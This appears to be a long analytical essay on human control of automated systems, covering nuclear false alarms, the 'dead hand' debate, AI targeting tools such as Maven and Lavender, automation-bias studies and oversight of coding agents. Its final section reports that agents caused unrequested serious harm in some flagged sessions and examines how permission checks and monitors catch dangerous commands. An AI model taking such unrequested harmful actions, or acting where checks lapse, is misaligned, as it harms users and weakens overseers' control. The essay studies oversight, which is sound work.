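Friendly fire in 2026 has so far added little to the evidence about automation. *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* (Ryan) reports US Central Command's statement that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three American F-15Es by mistake during attacks from Iran, and that it was investigating. *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* (Israel National News) cites a Wall Street Journal account that a Kuwaiti fighter fired all three missiles. On 4 December, the US lost an F-16 near Iran, probably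 to another American fighter, according to *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026). If these early accounts are right, pilots fired in both incidents. That would show that pilots can make such mistakes in a crowded war zone, but not whether automatic systems would have done better.

### Counter-drone weapons and the risk of delay

Because of small drones, ordinary bases and border posts now need air defence too. A wrong shot there usually does less harm, and there is often more time to decide. In February 2026, the US military used a laser near Fort Hancock, Texas, to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone. It belonged to Customs and Border Protection, another US agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West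 Texas* reports that the agency hadn't told the Pentagon its drone would be there, and that someone had recently aimed the same system at a party balloon.

Nobody was hurt at Fort Hancock, but a laser can endanger other aircraft. *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system* (Muntean, Skores and Dautrich, 2026) reports that after the earlier use of a laser, aviation officials closed the airspace over El Paso for a planned ten days, then reopened it after about eight hours. A senator called for a joint investigation by the inspectors general of three departments. A phone call between two agencies would probably have prevented the Fort Hancock mistake, and people have time to make that call when a drone is only watching the border.

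The military also claims a large benefit. CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* reports officials as saying that, in less than two weeks, a laser brought down 11 drones and drone activity at the border fell by 75%. The fall could have had other causes, such as smugglers moving elsewhere for a while. But a weapon that deters drones may have benefits beyond the drones it shoots down.

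On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone equipment. It tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the equipment, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the military's counter-drone task force. Legal reviews of weapons should take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) lists slow approval of radio frequencies among the other obstacles the memo is meant to remove. The memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged, so it mainly concerns the weeks before a unit gets a weapon rather than the decision to fire it.

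Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrections concern which lawyers handle the reviews. Officials must still record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction".

The memo is right to count delay as a harm, as the earlier formula does by including it in K. A base that waits six months for a jammer is undefended for that time. But the memo makes the harm of refusing much more visible than the harm of approving. An official who refuses a request has to explain the decision in writing to people whose job is to get the weapons into use. If approving a request requires no similar record, a cautious official will be tempted to approve doubtful ones.

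Under the memo, the services are also not to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This would avoid a lot of duplicated work, but moving identical equipment to a new place can be a material change. The automatic mode used in Patriot had suited Safeguard, but the Army ran into trouble partly because it underestimated how different Patriot's surroundings were. A laser that is safe on an empty test range could need a new review at a border where another agency flies its own drones.

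An earlier policy may help more with the decision to fire. ExecutiveGov reports that guidance Hegseth signed in December 2025 lets base commanders act against a threatening drone before it reaches the perimeter. If a drone flies at 20 metres a second, watching one extra kilometre gives the operator another 50 seconds to check who owns it. But a larger area will also contain more harmless drones, so the policy could lead to more mistakes if the operator fires earlier instead of using the time to check.

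### False alarms of a nuclear attack

Nuclear warning systems have also raised false alarms. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the command that warns the United States and Canada of attack, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. The data came from a simulated attack that had somehow got into the live system. Fighters took off, and missile crews went on alert. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alarm after about six minutes.

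On 3 June 1980, displays at the US bomber command showed two missiles approaching from submarines, then more than two hundred. Bomber crews started their engines. The numbers kept changing in odd ways, displays at different command posts disagreed, and the sensors had detected nothing. A failed 46-cent computer chip had caused the false alarm, and it caused another three days later.

The best-known case was on the Soviet side. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the Soviet Union feared retaliation after its forces shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September 1983, killing 269 people. Just after midnight on 26 September, its new satellite warning system, Oko, reported an American missile launch, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the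 new system, and ground radars confirmed nothing. The satellites had most likely detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported the alarm as a real attack. He later said he had thought the odds that it was real were about even. We also can't tell from these cases how often people would get such a decision right, because a false alarm that people believed could have led to a nuclear war that left nobody to study it.

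In all three false alarms, people caught the error by comparing different kinds of evidence. A machine could do some of this too. A simple rule that satellites and radars must agree would probably have stopped all three. Automation can shorten the time it takes to decide, but a computer would still have to wait, as a person does, for radar to confirm an attack. Radars can do that only when the missiles come into view, which may be many minutes after launch.

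### Commitments to keep people in control

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment the same year. At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

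Biden and Xi's commitment covers only the decision, whereas the posture review also covers the actions that inform it. The difference matters because all three false alarms began with wrong information. If a warning system showed with 99% certainty that an attack was under way, and recommended one response with four minutes left to act, the president would still make the decision but might have little real control over it.

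They also have limited legal force. A new administration can replace the posture review with its own, and the statement with Xi is a political commitment with no means of verification. In 2023, several members of Congress proposed a law to bar funding for nuclear launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, but it didn't pass. In December 2024, Congress adopted a weaker provision in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. The provision makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use. It stays in force under a new president unless Congress repeals it, but it sets no penalty. Its wording also resembles "positive human control", which had little effect in the case of Patriot.

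A treaty could add inspections, though it's unclear what inspectors would look for. They can count missiles in silos, but a software update could remove a human approval step without changing anything visible from outside. The commitment is probably credible mainly because few leaders would want a machine to have the power to start a nuclear war in their name.

### The argument for an American "dead hand"

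Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued the opposite in their 2019 War on the Rocks essay, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They wrote that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons were reducing the time between warning and impact. An enemy might destroy the president, the command system and many of the weapons before anyone could order a response, and deterrence could fail if the enemy believed this would work. They proposed that the United States consider an AI system that would detect an attack, decide on a response and direct it, using decisions leaders had made in advance.

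This is an argument for limits set in advance, not for letting a computer choose a nuclear strategy. A president with advisers and plenty of time could decide what should happen if a certain kind of attack destroyed Washington, and that decision could be better thought out than one made in six minutes in the middle of the night. The argument also accounts for the harm of waiting, as any honest comparison must.

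Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, said later that year that he supported military AI as strongly as anyone, but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. Luke O'Brien also replied in War on the Rocks, arguing that the United States should continue to reject a dead hand.

Advance decisions still depend on a correct warning. Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train or test the system on. An enemy, or a third country that wanted a war between the other two, could also try to deceive it. And a president who sets the conditions beforehand must foresee the strange events that might resemble an attack. Past examples include a training simulation, a faulty chip and sunlight on clouds.

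Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a surprise nuclear attack is one in a thousand each year, and that warning systems produce a convincing false alarm once every ten years. There are then a hundred false alarms for each real attack. An automatic launch system that dismissed 99% of the false alarms would still start a nuclear war by mistake about once in a thousand years. Even if it deterred every real attack, it would cause as many nuclear wars as it prevented.

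To be confident that the machine would dismiss 99% of false alarms, engineers would need to test it on about 300 realistic ones without a failure, by the 3/n rule. They could simulate that many, but simulations contain only the faults that somebody has thought of. The calculation favours the machine more if surprise attack is much more likely, or if people would do worse in the same few minutes, and neither seems impossible. But showing that people are unreliable isn't enough to justify using the machine, because there may be a third option in which nobody has to decide so quickly.

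### Gaining time

An interceptor that hits its target stops the attack, but a nuclear launch in response to a warning doesn't stop missiles already in flight, so the people in the target cities die either way. An early launch mainly saves missiles in silos that the attack would otherwise destroy. Its main benefit is therefore deterrence, which depends on the enemy expecting retaliation, and that retaliation could come hours later.

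The United States keeps some of its missile submarines hidden at sea, so it could still retaliate if an enemy destroyed every silo and bomber base. A president who waited for proof of an attack could lose the silos but not the ability to respond. If the alarm were false, waiting would do no harm. Losing some missiles in a real attack seems acceptable compared with starting a nuclear war by mistake, so Lowther and McGiffin's concern about short warning doesn't lead directly to automation.

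Their worry about the command system is harder to answer, because a submarine needs someone with the authority to order a launch. Airborne command posts, backup communications and a clear line of succession can reduce the danger without letting software act on a warning. These measures cost a lot and might fail, but their failure doesn't by itself start a war. A country with a few missiles in known places and no submarines can gain much less time. Its leaders might be more tempted to automate, or might give officers in the field permission to launch, which has its own dangers.

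A warship can gain time too, but less of it. It can detect missiles farther away, share data with aircraft, or put another layer of defence in front of Phalanx. Once a missile is five seconds away, it is too late for any of these, and the crew can't wait to see whether the missile is real. A wrong shot may kill an aircrew or, at worst, a planeload of passengers. This harm is terrible but limited, and commanders can make it less likely by turning on automatic mode only when they expect an attack and few friendly aircraft are near. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also treats supervised defences of this kind more leniently than most other autonomous weapons. The case for automatic fire is much weaker over the Texas border, where a commander can usually wait and make a call.

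The Soviet Union used automation to gain time in a nuclear crisis. Perimeter, the system that inspired the name "dead hand", became operational in 1985. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could launch rockets that broadcast the order to retaliate. Some of the people who worked on Perimeter said it was meant to relieve the pressure on leaders to launch at the first warning, since retaliation would be possible even if they waited and died. The system responded to explosions on Soviet soil, which sunlight on clouds can't imitate, and by the former officers' account, people still had to give the final order.

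## AI-assisted choice of military targets

An army that wants to bomb a headquarters, an arms store or a particular person usually has much longer to decide than a ship's crew facing an incoming missile. AI now helps to choose many of these targets, and the armies that use it say a person approves every strike. This approval is a useful check only if that person can recognise a wrong target and has the time and authority to reject it.

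### From data to an attack

The US military's main targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, grew out of a 2017 project to help analysts search drone footage. Google, the first contractor, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, the platform takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Algorithms trained on millions of labelled images detect and classify objects. On the screen, yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another program proposes a weapon for each target. A commander chooses among the options, and a unit carries out the attack.

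AI is therefore used at every step before the approval. Commanders may decide quite freely and still depend on software to determine which objects they consider and to provide much of what they know about them.

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. During the raid, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. The survivor said he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander had to judge during the raid whether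 the men inside were a threat. A low error rate in detecting vehicles would therefore be a poor guide to how often such strikes are mistaken.

### The allegations about Lavender and Gospel

The best-known allegations about AI targeting concern Israel's war in Gaza and come from two reports by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. The first, in November 2023, described Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which suggests buildings to bomb. The second, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), described a system of that name that marks people as suspected militants. According to The Conversation, a third system, called Where's Daddy?, alerts the military when a marked person comes home, often to his family.

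The second report, in +972 Magazine (2024), relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They alleged that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, a figure Abraham repeated in an interview with Democracy Now!. After a manual check of several hundred names found that about 10% were wrong, the army let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. In an extract on Longreads (2024), one officer said that people normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The officers also alleged that the army would accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and that on several occasions it accepted more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

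The Israeli military denied much of this. In a statement the Guardian published in April 2024, it said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently, and that it did not carry out strikes when it expected excessive harm to civilians.

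Other evidence supports parts of Abraham's account. The military said on its website in 2023 that it used Gospel to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview that year that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war a machine had produced 100 a day, half of which the military attacked. In December 2024, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, the New York Times reported that an order at the start of the war had let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law. The 20 seconds, the 10% error rate and the 37,000 names still come only from anonymous officers.

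Both sides may be partly right about the checks, because an army can require an independent examination of every target while officers under pressure make a much shorter check.

### What a twenty-second check is worth

If the officers' account is accurate, their check on identity did little to prevent mistakes. Hamas's fighters are men, so 20 seconds was enough to recognise that a woman had been listed by mistake. But Abraham's sources also described police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people with the same name as a militant, and people who used a phone that had once belonged to one. Many of them would have been men, whom the check would have missed. If one wrong name in ten belonged to a woman, the check would have cut the share of wrong targets from 10% to about 9%.

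The army could have spent more time on each name. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At ten minutes each, twenty officers would need about eight weeks. A shortage of time is therefore unlikely to have been the main obstacle to better checks, though the extra minutes would help only if the officers could see the raw intelligence and knew how to judge it.

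Even a perfect check on identity would have prevented only a small part of the harm. The earlier formula counts the harm from wrong actions, but a strike on a correctly identified militant can also kill his family and neighbours. If a hundred strikes meant for junior militants each killed five bystanders, a third or less of the alleged limit, 500 bystanders would die, while Lavender's error rate would mean that ten strikes were aimed at the wrong person. If the allegation is true, the number of deaths the army was willing to accept mattered far more than that error rate. An officer who faithfully applied the limit would approve those strikes however long he had to think.

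### Maven's speed and staffing

With Maven, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. A Pentagon official said in September that the number of Maven users had doubled since January, from about 50,000, largely because of the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the same conference that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

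Other published figures, which are counts of different things, come from Manson, in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), and from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank cited in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

| What the figure counts | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Targets Maven could process before it had language models | About 1,000 a day | GZERO Media |
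| Targets it could process with language models | 5,000 a day | GZERO Media |
| Recommendations it can generate | 1,000 an hour | Tom's Hardware |
| Targets it helped process on the first day of the Iran war | 1,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| Pace of US strikes in Iran after three weeks | 300–500 targets a day | Newsmax |
| Average over 38 days of the war | About 342 targets a day | Harper |

If 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations an hour, they would have 72 seconds for each. If the same 20 people worked twelve hours a day and reviewed only the 342 targets that the military struck, they would have about 42 minutes for each. These figures are hypothetical, because the Pentagon declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war. But the difference between them suggests that human control depends heavily on whether people or software reduce thousands of proposals to a few hundred.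 If software does it, people may have plenty of time to review the final list without knowing what the software left out.

*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Having the evidence on one screen should make contradictions easier to notice, but it might also leave an officer with fewer independent sources to check. In the nuclear false alarms, independent evidence exposed the error. In an article reposted on SoylentNews, the head of the US agency that analyses satellite images said that Maven would start sending commanders entirely machine-generated intelligence by June 2026. A commander who approves a strike on that basis may be the first person to examine the evidence.

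Manson describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first, then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why it had flagged each target. This looks like nominal approval, but it is one man's experience, and the clicks alone don't prove it, because a careful targeter would also have accepted nearly everything if the system was nearly always right.

An army could find out by mixing targets it knows are wrong into the queue, with a safeguard against striking them. Airports similarly add images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. The share of planted targets that officers rejected would estimate h in the earlier formula. The Pentagon may now be less able to run such tests. The same article cites a report by the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, that Defense Secretary Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing and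 closed the military's centre for protecting civilians.

### How readily people accept a suggestion

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use advice in a simple military task. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They first did five practice rounds without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had ten or seven seconds, and the picture hid some or all of the aircraft's distinguishing features. The last five rounds were harder than the first five.

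In each round, participants first gave their own answer. Most then saw a suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion came from an AI or a human analyst and whether it was right. They described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. In a control condition, participants saw no suggestion and could not change their answer.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after seeing a suggestion. This figure understates the influence of the advice. Right and wrong suggestions were equally likely, so about half would have agreed with the participant's first answer. If participants changed their answers only when the adviser disagreed, they did so in nearly half of those cases.

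Horowitz and Kahn had predicted that people with a little knowledge of AI would trust it most. The table shows the estimated chance that participants changed their answer after an AI's suggestion.

| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
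| Experience (programming or using AI) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The pattern fits the prediction and suggests that a short introductory course could make soldiers trust AI too much. The right-hand end of the curve is less certain, because only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both quiz questions fully right.

Half of the suggestions were correct, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. Participants also had good reason to want help, because during practice they got an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft right, compared with 2.5 for guessing. A trained analyst should do much better, and participants who did well during practice were slightly less likely to change their answers.

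More worryingly, people hardly distinguished between good and bad advisers. Describing the AI as extensively tested rather than still in testing raised the rate of switching by less than two percentage points. If the testing had really made the AI more reliable, people with calibrated trust would have shown a much larger difference.

People changed their answers three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. This is some evidence that pressure makes them rely on advice, but the harder rounds also showed less of the aircraft and always came last, so the effect of time pressure alone is unclear. Participants also had to form an opinion before they saw the suggestion, which gave them an advantage over the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues and over someone reviewing a list of targets.

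*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that automation bias can erode a user's control of an AI system.

### Whether the enemy sets the pace

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes between time that is scarce by nature and time that commanders make scarce. In nuclear warning, time is scarce by nature because the missiles' flight time sets the deadline. The paper treats the alleged practice in Gaza as a case of commanders making time scarce. One of Abraham's sources compared the work to a factory and said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated.

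One way to tell the two apart is to ask what an army would lose by waiting another hour. It may lose several lives if a crew is about to fire a rocket launcher, but it would probably lose nothing if the target is a concrete headquarters.

Before a strike on a person, someone must decide whether he is a militant, and then when and where to attack him. The first decision can be made weeks ahead. An alert that he has come home makes only the second urgent, because he may leave again. If the first decision takes another week, a militant may kill someone in that time. This is a real loss, but more reviewers would have avoided most of it.

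At the start of a bombing campaign, striking a thousand targets on the first day has a large benefit, because the enemy has not yet moved its launchers or hidden its commanders. But an attacker who chooses the date can examine the fixed targets beforehand, so approvals can be slow even though the strikes must be fast. Moving targets that appear later leave less time for approval, because the timing depends on the enemy.

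Rupert Jones, a retired British major general, argued for speed at a conference reported in Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*. He described war as a race in which an enemy who decides faster can gain momentum, even if the decisions are imperfect. This is convincing when two forces are manoeuvring against each other, but much less so when the targets are a list of people asleep at home. In such a race, the speed one side chooses also limits the time the other has, so each can honestly say that its enemy forces it to hurry. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, replied that people are more likely to trust a machine's decision when they have less time to overrule it.

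### The revised US doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the document for a report carried by NDTV. A chapter on the future describes current systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions" (in the loop) and foresees others in which AI initiates actions while people monitor (on the loop). The chapter adds that the speed of future wars and enemies' progress with AI may require completely autonomous systems.

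Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two positions are compatible, since one concerns the future and the other the present. But the official's assurance of a human in the loop covers only "critical" decisions, and both "critical" and "initiate" are vague. If "initiate" means being the first to pick out a possible target, AI already did that at Barisha in 2019.

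The argument from speed is partly circular because, according to the same doctrine, AI will "increase the tempo of operations". A military that uses AI to speed up its operations until they are too fast for people to approve has helped create the problem. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon used in the Iran war, fell out with the department partly because the company thinks AI isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

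### A standard for systems that only advise

Debates on human control of weapons have mostly concerned machines that choose and attack targets by themselves. Lavender and Maven are different because they advise and a person decides. Amoroso and colleagues argue that such systems need their own standard, which they call extended meaningful human control. Under this standard, the person should be able to judge whether the system's inferences are true, form a considered view of its recommendations, foresee the likely effects of acting on them, and reject bad advice. If the person can't do this, their approval doesn't serve what Amoroso and colleagues consider its most important purpose here, which is to catch the machine's failures.

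An officer who overrides the machine and turns out to be wrong will take the blame personally, whereas one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the machine. Accepting is therefore safer for the officer's career. Letting people reject any target doesn't remove this pressure, so an army might have to reward justified rejections or at least stop counting approvals as output.

Amoroso and colleagues propose interfaces that slow people down at the most serious decisions, a clear division of responsibility, and training in scepticism as well as in operating the system. They want these measures required by a treaty or, failing that, by national military manuals. Their standard is better than merely asking whether a person approved but, like NATO's model requirements, it doesn't specify how well someone must be able to judge an inference or how often they may fail.

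Any large bombing campaign is virtually certain to include some mistakes, even if people choose every target. This weakens the argument that Israel broke the law because a known error rate of about 10% made attacks on impermissible targets virtually certain. The stronger complaint is that officers allegedly skipped checks they had the time and staff to make. Both arguments depend on the allegations being accurate.

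Amoroso and colleagues also question whether AI saves as much time as it appears to. In nuclear warning, faster detection gives leaders extra minutes, but they may need those minutes to find out whether the attack is real. Similarly, if AI produces a list of targets faster, people may need the extra time to check it. Anyone who measures the time saved should subtract the time a proper check would take.

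### The case that AI can spare civilians

Supporters of military AI argue that it could make fewer mistakes than people. Keith Dear of the technology company Fujitsu, who spoke at the same conference as Jones, said that an army could test a machine on the law of war just as it tests a soldier, for example on whether it identifies a target correctly and keeps the harm proportionate. He argued that if the machine did better, it would be unethical not to hand over the decision. This is a serious argument, at least if performance is the only purpose of human control. Making the comparison would require tests with realistic targets and known answers. Proportionality would be much harder to test than identification, because people disagree about the right answer.

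AI can also check targets that people have chosen. Bloomberg reports that several targeting experts hope software could compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. The Pentagon is investigating a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. Bloomberg does not attribute that strike to AI. A program that warned of schools near any proposed target would be useful whether a person or an AI had proposed it, and a false alarm would usually take only a few minutes to resolve.

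Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, go further and call the traditional insistence on meaningful human control no longer adequate. They argue that more oversight of the technology won't by itself prevent misuse, and that armies should change their training, command structures and headquarters so that people can work with AI and challenge it. Like Amoroso and colleagues, they think a human presence guarantees little. Both groups want better-trained people, but Balis and O'Neill are much less inclined to slow the AI down.

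There is little public evidence that AI targeting has spared civilians. Shabibi examined US strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no sign that it had reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm rose, but Maven may not have caused the rise, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes there nine months before Maven was introduced, and that alone could have led to more deaths.

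A more accurate system can still do more harm in total if an army uses it to attack many more targets. By Kochavi's figures, Israel went from 50 targets a year to a rate of 36,500 a year, 730 times as many. Even if the share of wrong targets had fallen to a hundredth of what it was, there would have been about seven times as many wrong targets. A faster campaign might save lives by ending a war sooner, but nobody can assume that it will.

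If AI software reduces an hour of analysis to ten minutes, an army can use the other fifty minutes to check the target, or it can attack six targets in that hour instead of one. The extra checking would probably spare civilians, but armies seem more interested in attacking more targets, given the reported cut from 2,000 people to 20 and the pride officials take in the number of targets struck.

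## AI agents that write code and use computers

Software companies also have to choose between checking more and producing more, though their mistakes usually do far less harm than a bomb. Many now use AI agents, which are language models with tools for actions such as opening files, running commands or sending messages. An agent that writes code rarely has to act within seconds, so people could in principle check everything it does. But they don't have enough attention to do so, because one agent can take hundreds of actions in an afternoon and a developer may run several at once.

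### Where a person can control an agent

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in an online shop's checkout page. The model reads the request and proposes an action, such as opening a file. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. This loop may repeat a hundred times before the agent finishes, gets stuck or asks a question.

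Small error rates matter more when a task takes many steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, only about 37% of hundred-step tasks would be completed without an error. Agents can do better when they notice and fix their own mistakes. This is often possible with code, because a failed test shows up at the next step, but an agent can't take back an email that has already gone to a customer.

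The developer can control the agent at four points:

- Before it starts, she can restrict which files, accounts and networks it can reach.
- She can make it ask for permission before each action.
- She can let it work while she watches, and interrupt if something looks wrong.
- She can review the finished change before it goes live.

The final review is also a form of approval, but it covers the result of a hundred steps at once. The reviewer can block only effects that are delayed until then, not a message the agent already sent at step forty.

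People can interrupt an agent and then let it carry on. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes interventions that temporarily change a machine's behaviour, such as pausing it, taking over its work, or changing the data or rules it uses. Our developer might write one difficult function herself and then hand the task back. Herrmann argues that people shouldn't have to monitor AI in detail, and that an organisation should replace or reconfigure a system that constantly needs correcting.

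### What permission requests achieve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, which suggests that they pay attention to some questions. A plan is easier to judge than a command, because users know what they want but may not know what the command will do.

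To find out whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

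The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands over time, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Drivers similarly lose attention when they monitor a car that rarely fails.

Adding human review to the automated check would have helped very little. The automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and people stopped six of those. At their overall catch rate of 13.6%, they would have stopped about 16. The commands that the automated check missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise.

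Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It says that business customers who adopted the automated check, called auto mode, ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code, which colleagues can review before merging). The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer who might wipe out her own company's records would probably review commands more carefully. The commands were also planted and clearly dangerous, so the automated check might do worse on an agent's own mistakes, which can look like reasonable steps towards the goal.

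Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who keep manual approval may do riskier work, which could account for some of the difference.

Without an automated check, many users would not have carefully approved each action themselves. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscriptions. Auto mode returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Cursor, a rival coding tool, has a similar automated review, and the company behind it reports that only about 7% of chats that use the review are interrupted.

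In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Its published data come from Claude Code, so they are limited evidence about other kinds of work.

### How experienced users supervise agents

People change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published before auto mode became the default, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

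Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, a news site, gave less weight to the rise in interruptions, calling it slight. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. Others happened because the agent was slow or because the user wanted to do the next step. If experienced users are typical in this respect, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns. That could be enough if the agent rarely makes mistakes. The study doesn't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many mistakes they missed.

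Agents mostly work alone for short periods, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was smooth even when new models came out, which suggests that users were also becoming more willing to leave the agent alone. Claude Code also stops itself to ask for clarification, which is useful only if the agent knows when it is unsure. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

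Anthropic examined almost a million actions by a wider range of agents, which its customers had built on its models. About 80% of the actions seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Claude classified the actions and tended to overcount human involvement, so the true share is probably below 73%. Some of the actions may have been tests, and Anthropic couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later.

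If about 0.8% of actions are irreversible, an agent that asked permission only for those would make about four requests in a session of 500 actions, instead of hundreds. This would save a lot of attention, but it wouldn't be enough, since the paid testers missed more than 80% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The agent would also have to make the danger easier to see, for example by stating how many customer records a command would delete and whether a backup exists.

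### More code than people can review

Even if nobody approves an agent's individual actions, colleagues can review the finished code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this review at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year by using AI, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied them but took no part in the analysis.

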